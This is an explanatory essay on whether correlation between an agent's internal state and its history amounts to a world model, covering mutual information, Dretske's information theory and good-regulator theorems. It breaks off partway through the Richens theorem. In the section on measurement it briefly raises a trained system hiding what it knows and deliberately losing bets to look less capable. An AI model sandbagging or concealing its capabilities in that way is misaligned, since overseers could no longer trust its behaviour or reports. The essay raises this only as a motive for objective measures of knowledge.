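# Does correlation between an agent's internal state and its history amount to having a world model?

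## What do "model", "history" and "mutual information" mean here?

A world model is something inside an agent that stands in for its surroundings and lets the agent work out what is there, or what would happen if it acted, without looking or trying. The psychologist Kenneth Craik gave the idea its modern form in 1943 by suggesting that minds run small-scale models of reality to anticipate events. Psychologists, control engineers and AI researchers have since used the word "model" to mean different things. *Agentic World Modeling* (2026) gives an example of the resulting confusion. A computer-vision researcher may grade a world model on how faithful its generated video frames look, while a researcher in reinforcement learning (the training of agents by reward) grades it on whether the agent does better at its task, so nobody can compare the two sets of results.

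The terms are used loosely, but there is also a real disagreement. An agent with any working memory ends up in different internal states after different experiences, so its internal state depends statistically on what it has sensed and done and, usually, through that, on the world. On the correlation view, this dependence is already a model of the world, and some of its proponents would call it knowledge or even belief. Opponents add a further requirement, which may be that the agent can use the state, that it does use it, or that the state can be wrong. Judging between these views requires knowing what depends on what, and how much.

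### The loop and its letters

The usual setting is a loop. The agent acts, the environment responds, the agent receives an input, and then it acts again. Four letters name the parts:

- E, the environment state: the condition of the world outside the agent, which the agent usually sees only in part.
- S, the sensor reading: the agent's current input.
- X, the history: the sequence of the agent's inputs and outputs up to now.
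- M, the internal state: the condition of the agent's memory or machinery at a given time.

The agent has no direct access to E, and a single S is rarely enough to determine it. *A Succinct Summary of Reinforcement Learning* (2023) gives this as the reason for an agent to construct its own state as a function of X. Lu, Van Roy and colleagues (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning, Bit by Bit*, add the practical reason that X grows without end while memory is limited. In their scheme, the agent computes each new M from the old M, its latest action, the newest reading and possibly a random number, and X can influence the next action only through M. Fiderer, Barth and colleagues (2025), in *Information Thermodynamics of Agents*, distinguish this changeable memory from read-only memory, which is the fixed rule the agent uses to turn inputs and memories into actions. They compare read-only memory,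 which the history does not affect, to DNA or hardware.

The letters E, S and M come from *The evolution of representation in simple cognitive networks* by Marstaller, Hintze and Adami (2012), who evolved simulated agents to catch small falling blocks and avoid large ones. Other papers use these letters differently. *The thermodynamics of prediction*, by Still, Sivak and colleagues (2012), studies physical systems under a random driving signal and uses s for the system's internal state and x for the signal. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn*, by Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), uses M for the world model itself, a simplified image of the world that a simple function can recover from the network's internal activity, Z.

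| Source | Environment state (E) | History (X) | Sensor reading (S) | Internal state (M) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marstaller and colleagues | E | no symbol | S | M |
| Fiderer and colleagues | Z | past A and S | S | M |
| Lu and colleagues | no symbol | H | O | X |
| Still and colleagues | x | past x | x | s |
| Li and colleagues | W | X | X | Z |

The sources differ in what the information is about, as well as in notation. Lu and colleagues measure information about the environment's rules, meaning the probability of each observation after any given history and action. In their coin-tossing example, the unknown is how biased each coin is. E is a temporary condition, such as which face of one coin is up. *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (2026) also concerns rules, but looks for the information in the agent's policy (the rule that fixes which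 action it takes in each situation) instead of in its changing memory. An agent can have a lot of information about the rules and little about the temporary condition, or the reverse.

### Entropy and mutual information

Entropy, written H, is the average uncertainty about a variable, in bits. For a variable A with possible values a,

H(A) = −Σ p(a) log₂ p(a).

A fair coin has an entropy of one bit. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten has 0.469 bits, because a guess of "heads" will usually do. The conditional entropy H(A|B) is the uncertainty about A that remains, on average, after one has learned B. Mutual information is the drop from one to the other:

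I(A;B) = H(A) − H(A|B) = H(A) + H(B) − H(A,B).

The mutual information I(A;B) is the average number of bits of uncertainty about A that learning B removes. It is zero if A and B are independent and positive if they are dependent in any way, however complicated. It doesn't depend on labels, so swapping "heads" and "tails" throughout a memory leaves it unchanged. It is also symmetric, so a coin carries as much information about a memory of the coin as the memory carries about the coin.

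Mutual information is defined for a probability distribution over possible runs, not for a single run. If a memory chip's state at one moment is treated as the only possible state, it has zero mutual information with anything. Someone therefore has to specify which runs are possible and how likely each is. Lu and colleagues use the probabilities over environments to express the designer's own uncertainty.

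### A coin and three readings

Suppose E is the face of a fair coin, heads or tails, which doesn't change while a sensor reads it three times. Each reading is right 90% of the time, and the errors are independent. The agent only takes readings, so X is the sequence of three readings. M might hold the last reading, the majority vote, the number of heads (0 to 3), or all three readings in order.

Before any reading, H(E) is 1 bit, so I(M;E) is 1 bit minus the uncertainty about E that remains once M is known. Here h(p) denotes the entropy of a two-way choice with probabilities p and 1 − p.

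The last reading is wrong with probability 0.1. It leaves h(0.1) = 0.469 bits, and I(M;E) = 0.53.

The vote is wrong when two or three of the readings are wrong, which has probability 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028. Knowing the vote therefore leaves h(0.028) = 0.184 bits of uncertainty about E, so I(M;E) = 1 − 0.184 ≈ 0.82 bits.

The count does a little better because it distinguishes a unanimous result from a split one. The three readings agree with probability 0.9³ + 0.1³ = 0.730. The odds on the face they show are then 729 to 1, which leaves 0.015 bits of uncertainty. The readings split two to one with probability 0.270. Two of them then cancel out, so the odds are 9 to 1, as after a single reading, and 0.469 bits remain. The average remaining uncertainty is 0.730 × 0.015 + 0.270 × 0.469 = 0.138 bits, so I(M;E) = 1 − 0.138 ≈ 0.86 bits.

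The full recording also gives 0.86, because it adds only the order of the readings to the count, and the odds on heads are the same for every order. The count is therefore a sufficient statistic for E, meaning a summary of the history that keeps all the information in the history about a chosen target.

The mutual information between memory and history, I(M;X), has different values. Each of the four memories is a function of X, so X leaves no uncertainty about M, and I(M;X) equals H(M). The last reading and the vote are each heads half the time, so each gives 1 bit. The count has probability 0.365 for each of 0 and 3 and probability 0.135 for each of 1 and 2, which gives 1.84 bits. Of the eight possible recordings, the two unanimous ones have probability 0.365 each and the six mixed ones 0.045 each, which gives 0.730 × 1.454 + 0.270 × 4.474 = 2.27 bits.

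| What M holds | I(M;X), with the history | I(M;E), with the coin | With a fourth reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last reading | 1.00 | 0.53 | 0.32 |
| Majority vote | 1.00 | 0.82 | 0.46 |
| Count of heads | 1.84 | 0.86 | 0.47 |
| Full recording | 2.27 | 0.86 | 0.47 |

### Past, world and future

The three columns should be kept separate, though writers often call them all "information in the agent". In the coin example, the last reading and the vote carry the same amount of information about the history, but the vote carries 50% more about the coin. The recording carries 0.43 bits more about the history than the count does, but the extra information is only about which reading was the odd one out. That depends on the sensor's errors and is irrelevant to the coin.

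In a real agent the gap can be wider. Lu and colleagues describe an agent that keeps a fading tally of its own recent actions so that it can favour actions it has not tried lately when exploring. The tally depends on X by construction. They nevertheless classify it as "algorithmic state", data that nobody intends as information about the environment, rather than "epistemic state", which holds what the agent has learned.

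The last column shows how much information each memory shares with a future input, in this case a fourth sensor reading of the same coin. The third reading matches the fourth with probability 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82, so the two share 1 − h(0.82) = 0.32 bits. The other entries are calculated the same way. Because the sensor is noisy, even perfect knowledge of the coin would give only 0.53 bits about the fourth reading. If someone tosses the coin again just before that reading, all four entries in the last column fall to zero, but the memories still share as much information as before with the old readings and with the coin's earlier state.

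Still and colleagues build their theory on this difference. They call the information that M shares with the present signal memory, and the information it shares with the next signal predictive power. They call the excess of memory over predictive power "useless nostalgia" and prove that it is proportional to the energy the system wastes when the signal changes. They also say that the system computes an "implicit model" of its environment, so for them a molecule that responds to a changing signal already has a model, and the remaining question is how good that model is. Fiderer and colleagues instead measure the predictive gap, which is the information about the next input that is in the history but missing from M. For the coin that stays put, the gap is 0.15 bits if M is the last reading, less than 0.01 bits if it is the vote, and zero if it is the count or the recording.

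Once an agent's actions affect what it senses, "the next input" becomes ambiguous too. Baltieri, Torresan and colleagues (2026), in *World models of environment, agent and joint agent-environment systems*, group histories together when they lead to the same predictions. The groups depend on whether one wants to predict what the environment would return under any course of action, what the agent would do given any inputs, or what this agent and this environment will actually produce together. In their example, an agent can toss a coin or leave it lying, and gets a noisy reading either way. If the agent might leave the coin for any number of turns, evidence can accumulate without limit, and a full model of the environment needs infinitely many states. But if the coin is coupled to a controller that never leaves it for more than two turns in a row, five states are enough to predict everything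 the pair will do. A memory with those five states would perfectly model the pair's joint behaviour, but it would be a poor model of how the coin behaves with other controllers.

### The data processing inequality

However cleverly an agent works over its history, it cannot squeeze out more about the world than the history contains. The data processing inequality makes this exact. If M depends on E only by way of X, so that anyone who knew X would learn nothing further about E from M, then

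I(M;E) ≤ I(X;E).

Three readings can provide at most 0.86 bits of information about the coin. The count and the recording reach this ceiling, but the vote and the last reading fall short. Adding random numbers to the computation does not help, because they carry no information about the coin. In a rich environment, even reaching the ceiling may be impossible. Lu and colleagues point out that keeping everything relevant can require more memory than any bounded machine has, so the designer has to choose what the agent should keep.

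The condition about X matters as much as the inequality. Suppose an engineer looks at the coin and sets the memory to match before the first reading. M can then hold the full bit regardless of the history. If X begins only when the agent is switched on, design, earlier training and evolution can also give M information that doesn't come through X. *Intelligence as Useful Structure* (2026) proposes measuring this kind of information, specifically what M carries about future conditions that matter to the system's survival or goals, beyond what the current history already supplies. All four coin memories score zero on this measure because each is a function of the readings and so adds no information to them.

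### From carrying information to believing

"Carries information" is the weakest of several phrases that people treat as equivalent. It means only that I(M;E), the mutual information between M and E, is greater than zero. This definition includes no concept of error. The 2.8% of runs in which the vote comes out wrong are part of the reason I(M;E) is 0.82 and not 1, but that figure does not classify any individual run as a mistake.

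Saying that an agent "has a model" usually implies that something could get answers from its internal state. *Physical AI* (2026) calls world models compact, queryable descriptions of how an environment can change. It requires the internal state to preserve answers, but not necessarily to reproduce every observation. By that standard, the count seems a better candidate than the recording because it is smaller and just as informative about the coin. *General agents contain world models* (2025) cites the neuroscientist Karl Friston's claim that an agent does not have a model of its world but is one. On that view, the model would include the agent's fixed machinery as well as its memory, M.

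A representation is about something and can be right or wrong about it. Its content is what it represents as true, and its vehicle is the physical state that carries that content. If the agent stores the vote as a 1 or a 0 in a register, and a 1 means "the coin shows heads", then the register is the vehicle, and the agent misrepresents the coin whenever the vote is wrong. But the bits alone don't determine what a 1 means. The register correlates perfectly with whether at least two readings came up heads, and if that is what a 1 means, the register is never wrong. Marstaller and colleagues have a different reason for not calling bare correlation "representation", which is that a purely reactive agent has plenty of it, and so does a camera, whose internal state merely copies what came in through the lens.

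"Believes" has a technical sense and an ordinary one. In engineering, a belief is a probability distribution over the possible states of E, which the agent updates with each reading by Bayes' rule. A count of three corresponds to a belief of 99.9% in heads, and a count of two to 90%. In philosophy and ordinary speech, a belief is something a subject takes to be true, which combines with other beliefs and desires to produce action. The count determines the probability, but that doesn't establish that anything in the agent treats the count as a probability. An agent could store the count forever without acting on it.

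### Three deflationary claims and a demanding definition

People who think "inner model" is too strong a term have quite different objections, and it is easy to argue for one objection and conclude another.

Some hold that a model is nothing more than correlation. On this view, models are real and very common, and they need neither a user nor a standard of correctness. All four coin memories have a model, including the recording, and they differ only in what they share information with and how many bits they share.

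Others hold that the model belongs to an observer's description. The chip has voltages, and an observer supplies the rule that a high voltage means "heads" (an interpretation map). A different observer may supply a different rule. This view is hard to reconcile with the reduction, because mutual information stays the same under every relabelling and so needs no such rule. But the reduction still depends on an observer to choose the variables and probabilities before mutual information can be calculated.

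The remaining claim is that talk of content is a convenient way of explaining what a mechanism does. Someone who holds this view can accept that the mechanism is real, that it counts heads, and that the count tracks the coin. They deny only that "it represents the coin as heads" states a further fact, and treat it as a gloss that helps researchers see what the mechanism is good for. The philosopher Frances Egan defends a version of this view for cognitive science. The view is compatible with any amount of mutual information between M and E.

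*A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026), by the Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory, gives a more demanding definition. A world model must cover the environment's hidden state, how that state produces observations, and how it changes under the agent's actions. The agent can then infer the current state, imagine what could happen next and evaluate interventions. Good predictions alone don't meet this definition, since a video generator can produce realistic futures and still be unreliable for control if it loses track of hidden state or of cause and effect. *World Models* (2026), a survey, also includes the effects of actions in its definition. Li and colleagues require only that a system represent the current state of the world in some nontrivial way, not that it be able to simulate what an action would do.

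If correlation is enough for a model, each of the coin agent's four memories contains one. Under the Shanghai definition, none of them does, because nothing in a vote, a count or a recording bears on what would happen if the agent picked up the coin and tossed it again.

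## Why might correlation be thought enough?

A definition that excludes all four coin memories may seem to ask too much. The correlation view asks for as little as possible, and the best case for it has five premises:

1. Mutual information does not depend on what an agent is made of or on how it stores things.
2. It comes in degrees, as knowing about something does.
3. An investigator can measure it without first finding any "beliefs" in the system.
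4. Its definition assumes no prior notion of meaning.
5. Any condition that someone adds to it is either more statistics or a reference to somebody's purposes.

A defender of the view that correlation is enough concludes that any stricter requirement would be arbitrary. On this view, an agent has a model of whatever its internal state shares information with, and the more impressive kinds of model are special cases.

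### Material, degrees and measurement

The premise about material is true, and it solves a real problem. In *Problems facing a correspondence theory of knowledge*, the researcher Alex Flint (2021) asks what it would mean, in terms of physics alone, for knowledge to build up in some region of a sealed shipping container full of animals, plants and computers. Resemblance to the surroundings works as an answer for a paper map, which looks more like the coastline as someone draws it, but not for a map in computer memory, which looks nothing like a coastline. Mutual information works for both. In another post from the same series, Flint imagines a computer that searches the container with a camera and stores the location of a certain object. Anyone who reran the search many times, moving the object each time, would find that the computer's final state depended on the object's location, whatever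 code the computer used and even if they didn't know it was a computer.

The same indifference to coding has a drawback. Suppose an agent looks at a fair coin, compares it with a random bit, and writes down only whether the two match. Neither the note nor the random bit alone shares any information with the coin, but together they determine it. Whether the agent has this one bit of information about the coin therefore depends on whether the investigator counts only one of them or both as part of the agent.

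Mutual information comes in degrees, and models do vary from sketchy to detailed. But there can still be a threshold below which a state doesn't count as a model, just as not everything with weight is heavy.

The view looks most attractive to someone with Flint's concerns when it is used for measurement. Flint wants to know whether a robot vacuum cleaner has unexpectedly learned a lot about human psychology, or whether a trained system is hiding what it knows. He therefore wants a test that doesn't rely on the system's answers, or even its bets, because a deceptive system could lose money on purpose to look less capable. Calculating mutual information requires only a region, its environment and a probability distribution over runs.

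Correlation is harder to estimate than to define. Suppose an investigator runs the container a thousand times and records every atom of a rock inside. The rock will never be in exactly the same state twice, so each recorded state will go with exactly one location of the object. In the raw frequencies, the rock's state will therefore seem to determine the location perfectly, even if the two are independent. To get a sensible estimate, the investigator must group the rock's states, and choosing the groups requires some idea of where to look. Flint fairly sets practical detection aside as a separate problem, but this makes the third premise more secure for the definition of correlation than for any actual measurement of it.

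### Smoke, spots and gauges

The idea that information exists without anyone to interpret it predates the current debate. In 1957 the philosopher Paul Grice distinguished two uses of the word "means". Smoke means fire, and certain spots mean measles, although nobody intends them to. Grice called this natural meaning. We can't sensibly say that the spots mean measles but the patient doesn't have it. By contrast, three rings on a bus bell can mean that the bus is full even when the conductor has made a mistake and the bus is half empty.

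The philosopher Fred Dretske tried to explain the mind using only the natural kind. His 1981 book *Knowledge and the Flow of Information* starts from Claude Shannon's mathematical theory of communication, which supplies the definitions of entropy and mutual information. In *Précis of Knowledge and the Flow of Information*, Dretske (1983) complains that cognitive scientists tend to treat information as something minds assign to otherwise meaningless events. He thinks this is backwards, because a theory of mind has to explain the ability to interpret. On his account, tracks, starlight and the surroundings of tree-dwelling animals contained information long before anyone existed to read it.

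His definition concerns a signal, r, and a condition at its source, that s is F:

r carries the information that s is F if and only if P(s is F | r, k) = 1 and P(s is F | k) < 1.

Here k is whatever the receiver already knows about the possibilities at the source. A fuel gauge carries the information that some petrol is left only if the probability of this, given the reading, is exactly one. Information in this sense cannot be false, and Dretske compares false information to a decoy duck, which is not a kind of duck. Grice's natural meaning cannot be false either.

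He also requires a lawful connection between the signal and its source. A thermometer that reads 72°F carries information about the room it is in, but not about another room that happens to be at 72°F, because it would have given the same reading if that other room had been colder.

Dretske gives three reasons for holding that a signal carries the information that s is F only if it makes the probability that s is F equal to one. First, suppose 0.9 were enough. A signal could then make it 0.91 probable that s is F and 0.91 probable that s is G while leaving the probability of both below 0.9, so it would carry each piece of information but not the two together. Second, Dretske holds that if C carries the information that B, and B carries the information that A, then C must carry the information that A. He calls this the xerox principle, after the photocopier. With a threshold of 0.9 the principle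 could fail, because C could make B 0.91 probable and B could make A 0.91 probable while the probability of A given C was below 0.9. Third, Dretske links information to knowledge. If someone draws a ball at random from a bag of 94 red balls and 6 white ones, nobody can know from the contents of the bag alone that the ball is red, and Dretske sees no reason to say that anyone has that information.

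This is much stricter than the correlation view. In the coin example, a count of three heads makes it 99.9% probable that the coin shows heads, but that is not enough for the count to carry the information that it does. None of the four memories carries that information, although the count shares 0.86 bits with the coin. A count of three does carry the information that all three readings came up heads.

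Dretske's other disagreement with the view is about what information is for. Shannon's quantities are averages over everything a source might send, and Dretske points out that content cannot be averaged. One can average the amounts of information in a message about a grandmother's stroke and a message about a daughter's wedding, but not what the messages are about. He also did not think that carrying information was enough for belief. He took a belief to be an internal structure that has acquired, through learning, the role of carrying a certain kind of information, and he used that role to explain how a belief can be false.

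### Doing without certainty

Hardly any real signal meets Dretske's standard. In *Probability and information*, a commentary on the précis, the philosopher Patrick Suppes discusses a Geiger counter whose click is supposed to guarantee that an alpha ray was emitted. No counter in a complicated experiment is 100% efficient, and physicists expect some misses and false alarms. He says it would be absurd to conclude that such an experiment conveys no information. Measurements of continuous quantities also contain errors, and scientists have developed a theory of these errors since the eighteenth century because they can't eliminate them entirely. In ordinary speech, too, a lawyer's office can have information about his whereabouts when it knows only his travel plans.

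Suppes isn't troubled by Dretske's arguments for certainty either. Two probable claims may be less probable together than separately, but this is a standard fact about probability, and people already become more sceptical of a conclusion as it depends on more premises. Information also decays as it passes from one person to another, and people plan for that. In the coin example, one reading with a 10% error rate shares 0.53 bits with the coin, and a copy of that reading, made with the same error rate, shares 0.32. The data processing inequality, a weaker rule than the xerox principle, allows for such losses.

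Dretske had already argued that certain possibilities don't count, such as a fault in a doorbell's wiring. In 1988 he relaxed his definition further, replacing the demand for a law with a demand that something explain why the correlation persists. Andrea Scarantino, in *Information as a Probabilistic Difference Maker* (2015), thinks this is still too strict because the correlation has to be perfect, and children who ring the bell and run away would make it imperfect. Scarantino splits Dretske's definition into two parts. The first is incremental information, which a signal carries about a state of affairs if it raises or lowers that state's probability relative to some background data. The second is the degree of overall support, which is how probable the state then is, all things considered.

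To measure the change, Scarantino uses

log₂ [P(s is F | r) / P(s is F)],

which applies to a single signal and a single state. In the coin example, a count of three heads gives 1.00 bits in favour of heads and 8.5 bits against tails. A count of two gives 0.85 bits for heads and 2.3 against tails. Counts of one and zero give the same figures with the faces swapped. Averaged over every combination of count and face, weighted by how often each occurs and with the "against" figures counted as negative, these come to 0.86 bits, the mutual information between the count and the coin. This partly answers Dretske's complaint about averages, because the average is now built out of quantities that belong to particular signals and particular states.

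Brian Skyrms, a philosopher who studies how signalling evolves, had taken a similar approach in his 2010 book *Signals*. He identifies a signal's content with the changes it makes to the probability of each possible state. Dretske's case is the extreme one, in which a signal reduces the probability of some states to zero. In the simple games Skyrms uses, a sender sees the state of the world and sends one of several arbitrary signals, and a receiver who sees only the signal chooses an act. Both gain if the act suits the state. Through trial and error, the signals can come to carry information about the states, although none of them meant anything at the start.

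These games are good evidence that information needs no prior meaning, but weaker evidence for the correlation view as a whole, because each includes a receiver who uses the signal and a payoff for using it well. Relaxing Dretske's definition also gives up the tie to truth that made natural meaning look like meaning. Suppose an alarm call raises the probability of an eagle from 1% to 20%. The call carries 4.3 bits in favour of an eagle, but there is still probably no eagle. It therefore carries information *about* eagles, but not the information *that* an eagle is near.

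### Starting small and building up

The most direct recent statement of the correlation view is a comment on Flint's post about the computer in the container. Flint argues in the post that mutual information is necessary for knowledge but not sufficient. The commenter suggests starting with very basic definitions anyway, such as "knowledge is just mutual information", and adding to them later to account for more complicated kinds of knowledge.

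The commenter justifies this low threshold by arguing that people describe things objectively because it helps them communicate. The word "car", for example, works both for someone looking at the front of a car and for someone looking at its side. A good objective description should therefore translate between as many points of view as possible, and the safest way to avoid excluding anyone who matters is to allow every physical object a point of view. An object then experiences an event just by sharing information with it, as if it had felt the shock waves. The commenter jokingly calls this "little baby panpsychism" but denies seriously claiming that all objects are conscious.

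The comment defines know-how just as modestly, as the ability to take part successfully in a pattern. A screw "knows how" to fit a threaded hole of the right size, and to go further in when turned one way and come out when turned the other. An object learns, relative to some goal, if experience tends to increase the range of situations in which it meets that goal. The comment then links the two kinds of knowledge by calling information an object has gained *accessible* relative to a goal if having it makes the object better at pursuing that goal. If an event near a sleeping person slightly rearranges some of their cells, they have information about the event, but it isn't accessible relative to any goal of theirs that matters.

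For example, if the coin agent's goal is to win a fixed, even-money bet on the coin, it wins 90% of the time using the last reading and 97.2% using the vote. It also wins 97.2% using the count, because it backs the majority either way. The count's extra information is therefore not accessible relative to this goal. It becomes accessible if the agent can choose its stake, because the agent can then bet more when the readings are unanimous.

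Flint liked the simplicity of the proposal and agreed that knowledge has a lot to do with usefulness, but he replied that the proposal requires a definition of a goal.

The gap is serious because, without some limit on goals, the definition of accessibility excludes nothing. If M and E share any information, some combinations of internal state and environment state occur more often than they would if the two varied independently. Suppose the goal is to end up in one of those combinations. The object meets this goal more often because of the information it has, so the information counts as accessible, whether the object is a rock or a navigator. The comment refers to "significant" goals that a creature's learning tracks, which is the right sort of limit, but it doesn't explain what makes a goal significant.

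### Accepting the counterexamples

Flint's main objection to the correlation view is that it implies a rock in orbit knows about human affairs, because light from the Earth leaves traces in it. In reply, the commenter duck_master accepts this, arguing that the rock has the knowledge because someone who examined it for long enough at the quantum level could recover the information. On this view, what an object knows depends on the level of description. Described as an ordinary macroscopic object, the same rock contains information only about things like its rough chemistry and largest fractures.

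This position is consistent, and calling it absurd doesn't refute it. Another commenter, TAG, asked how knowledge could ever be absent on such a view. The answer was that knowledge can't be absent altogether, but an object can lack knowledge of a particular fact if nothing relates the two. So the view makes distinctions, but not the ones Flint needs. He wouldn't be very worried if his vacuum cleaner had stored some videos of people, but he might switch it off if it had worked out how people think. Since the videos may contain all the data needed to work that out, he wants a definition of knowledge that requires the information to be ready for use in action.

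In response, duck_master changed the definition so that an object knows a fact if it contains a sufficiently simple representation of it. The knowledge is actionable if an agent with access to the representation could act on it without too much difficulty. A computer that stores only cryptographic hashes of what it observes (scrambled summaries that nobody can feasibly reverse) would have knowledge that it could not act on. Flint replied that simplicity isn't enough. Marks on a piece of wood that record the moon's path over many nights are a very simple representation, but they don't give anyone the power that a textbook of Newtonian mechanics does. The new definition also loses the main advantage of the original, because it relies on "representation", one of the words that mutual information was supposed to explain.

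Mathematics causes a different problem, and duck_master's first comment makes an exception for it. The product of 384,384 and 20,201 has only one possible value, so its entropy is zero and no internal state can share any information with it. But a person can fail to know the product and then learn it from a calculator. For abstract facts like this, duck_master proposes asking what an agent would answer or bet, which is the kind of test Flint wanted to avoid.

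### Statistics or purposes

The argument depends mostly on the fifth premise, which leaves out causes. The discussion under Flint's posts seems at first to support the premise, since simplicity looks like more statistics and accessibility brings in a goal. But a causal requirement fits neither option. A falling barometer and an approaching storm share information, yet pushing the needle down doesn't bring on a storm. Someone who requires a model to include the effects of the agent's actions is therefore asking for more than mutual information between passive records can establish, without appealing to anyone's purposes. Dretske's requirement of a lawful connection also falls outside the two options.

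Even if every further condition were statistical, it wouldn't follow that the weakest one is enough. "More than zero bits" and "enough bits to predict the next input" are both statistical conditions, and they are equally objective. The long comment chooses the weakest to avoid leaving out anyone who matters, which is a reason for caution about whose point of view to consider but has little bearing on what a model is.

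Bringing purposes into the definition of a world model is not obviously a mistake either. An animal needs food whether or not anyone is watching, and if goals of that sort can be defined in physical terms, a condition that mentions them need not depend on an observer. That would answer the worry that observers supply the purposes, so that a system would gain or lose a model when someone took a different interest in it.

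The argument does establish that mutual information is a common measure. Given the same environment variable and the same probabilities, we can compare a register, a nerve cell and a neural network by how many bits each shares with that variable. The argument also establishes that a system cannot keep track of E without the correlation, because if M shares no information with E, a guess at E based only on M can be no better than one made without M. But the first four premises would be just as true if we called the quantity "traces" instead of "knowledge" or "a model", and nothing in the argument so far is a reason to prefer the stronger words.

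## Does successful behaviour require information about the world?

Several theorems seem to supply the missing reason to count correlation as a world model. Roughly, they show that an agent cannot do well without information about its environment, and some of the people who prove them call that information a model. If the model that success requires is mutual information, then the correlation view is more than a choice of words. Whether this argument works depends on each theorem's definitions of "success" and "model", and on where in the agent the information is.

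### Conant and Ashby's good regulator

The oldest of these results comes from cybernetics, the mid-twentieth-century study of control and feedback. In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, Conant and Ashby (1970) consider a system whose state varies, a regulator that responds to it, and an outcome that depends on both. A regulator is good if it makes the entropy of the outcome as low as possible.

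For example, suppose the system is a fair coin, and the regulator sees how it lands and then presses one of three buttons. On heads, buttons A and B light a green lamp and C lights a red one. On tails, C lights the green lamp and A and B light the red one. A regulator that presses A on heads and C on tails always gets green, so the outcome has zero entropy. A regulator that chooses between A and B at random on heads, and still presses C on tails, does just as well.

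Conant and Ashby first prove that the best regulators get only one outcome from each state of the coin. If a regulator sometimes got green and sometimes red from the same state, it could make the outcome more predictable by always going for whichever colour is more common overall. Several responses may produce the same outcome, as A and B do on heads, but choosing between them at random gains nothing. Conant and Ashby treat this as needless complexity and keep one response for each state. The regulator's response is then a function of the system's state, and they call this function a model.

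The title covers every good regulator, but the theorem excludes the one that chooses between A and B at random. Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) make this criticism in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, before proving their own regulator theorem, in which an observer supplies the interpretation. The 1970 abstract is narrower than the title, limiting the claim to regulators that are "maximally both successful and simple". But it also states that such a regulator must be isomorphic with the system, which would require a one-to-one match, whereas the function in the theorem can give several states the same response.

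A regulator can even give the same response to every state. Suppose a fourth button, D, lights the green lamp whatever the coin shows. A regulator that always presses D is perfectly successful and as simple as possible, but its response shares no information with the coin. *General agents contain world models* raises the same objection, that the supposed model could be a constant. So Conant and Ashby's theorem doesn't show that success requires any mutual information.

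### Wentworth's repair

The researcher John Wentworth repaired the theorem in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (2021). He says the original may have the most misleading title and summary he has seen on a mathematics paper, because modelling a system usually means reconstructing the values of its variables, which the theorem does not require.

In Wentworth's version, the regulator sees only evidence about the system, such as noisy readings, and must store what it needs in memory before a further input specifies its task and it acts. Wentworth argues that this bottleneck can force the regulator to use a model. If two histories of evidence support different probabilities for the system's state, and the possible tasks are varied enough, then some task calls for a different action after each history, so a memory that merged them would sometimes lead to a worse choice. Merging histories that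 support the same probabilities does not worsen the choice on any task. The smallest memory that allows the best action on every task therefore corresponds one to one with the probability distribution over the system's state given the evidence.

In the example of a coin and three noisy readings, that memory is the count of heads. Suppose that after the readings someone offers the agent a ticket that pays £1 if the coin shows heads, at a price the agent learns only then. It should buy if the probability of heads is higher than the price. At 50p, the majority vote is enough. At 95p, it has to distinguish a count of three (99.9% heads) from a count of two (90%), and at 5p, a count of one (10%) from a count of zero (0.1%). It therefore needs the exact count but not the order of the readings.

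"Model" now means a probability distribution over the hidden state, which is much closer to what an engineer calls a belief. The theorem also concerns M, the changing memory in the correlation view. But it still covers only the smallest adequate memory, since a full recording allows equally good choices. It also depends on the variety of tasks, since an agent that only ever faces the 50p ticket can do as well as possible with the vote. *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* relaxes a different assumption of the 1970 paper, that the system's state and the regulator's response fully determine the outcome.

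### A price in bits

In 2000, the physicists Hugo Touchette and Seth Lloyd found a more direct link between control and mutual information. They compared open-loop control, in which a controller acts without looking, with closed-loop control, in which its action depends on a measurement. Write ΔH for the amount by which the controller lowers the entropy of the system's state in one step. Their bound is

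ΔH(closed) ≤ ΔH(open) + I(M;E),

where M is the controller's state after the measurement, E is the system's state before the action, and ΔH(open) is the largest drop that any blind action can produce from any starting probabilities.

To see why this holds, suppose M has taken a particular value. The controller's action depends only on M, so it is now a blind action on a system whose remaining uncertainty is, on average, H(E|M). That action can remove at most ΔH(open) more. The measurement had already lowered the uncertainty from H(E) to H(E|M), a drop of I(M;E). Average uncertainty about the result is at least as high without knowing M as with it, so the total drop is at most ΔH(open) + I(M;E).

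Suppose a controller can either turn over a fair coin or leave it alone. If it acts without seeing the coin, neither action lowers the coin's entropy, so ΔH(open) is zero. A controller that sees the coin perfectly and turns it over whenever it shows tails removes the whole bit of entropy, using one bit of information. If the controller has only one reading, which is right 90% of the time, the coin ends up heads 90% of the time. The coin's entropy then falls from 1 bit to 0.469, a drop of 0.53 bits, which equals the information the reading shares with the coin.

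The majority vote also reaches the bound, with a drop of 0.82 bits. The count shares 0.86 bits with the coin but falls short of the bound. Its drop is still 0.82 bits, because the controller does the same thing after a unanimous result as after a split one with the same majority.

This theorem supports the correlation view more directly than any of the others, because it sets a minimum on I(M;E) itself. A controller that reduces the system's entropy by half a bit more than the best blind action must share at least half a bit of information with the system. But the minimum applies only to the improvement over blind action. A controller that can pick up the coin and lay it heads up can remove all the uncertainty without looking. Alfred Harwood, Jose Faustino and Alex Altair point out in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* that the bound also covers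 only one kind of goal, entropy reduction, over a single step. By that measure, a controller that always leaves the coin showing tails does as well as one that always leaves it showing heads.

### Reading the rules off an agent's choices

*General agents contain world models*, by Jonathan Richens and colleagues at Google DeepMind, is more ambitious. It aims to refute the roboticist Rodney Brooks's claim that the world is its own best model, so that intelligent behaviour needs no internal one. The paper defines a world model as an approximation of the environment's transition probabilities, P(e′|e,a), the chance that action a taken in state e leads to state e′. Anyone who has these probabilities can predict the effects of any course of action.

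The theorem assumes an environment with finitely many states, at least two actions and rules that never change, in which the agent can get from any state to any other. The agent sees the state and follows a deterministic policy, which maps the history and a goal to an action. A goal is a sequence of sub-goals, such as reaching the kitchen and then turning on the dishwasher, or a choice between several such sequences. A goal's depth is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence. An agent is competent up to a given depth if, for every goal up to that depth, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

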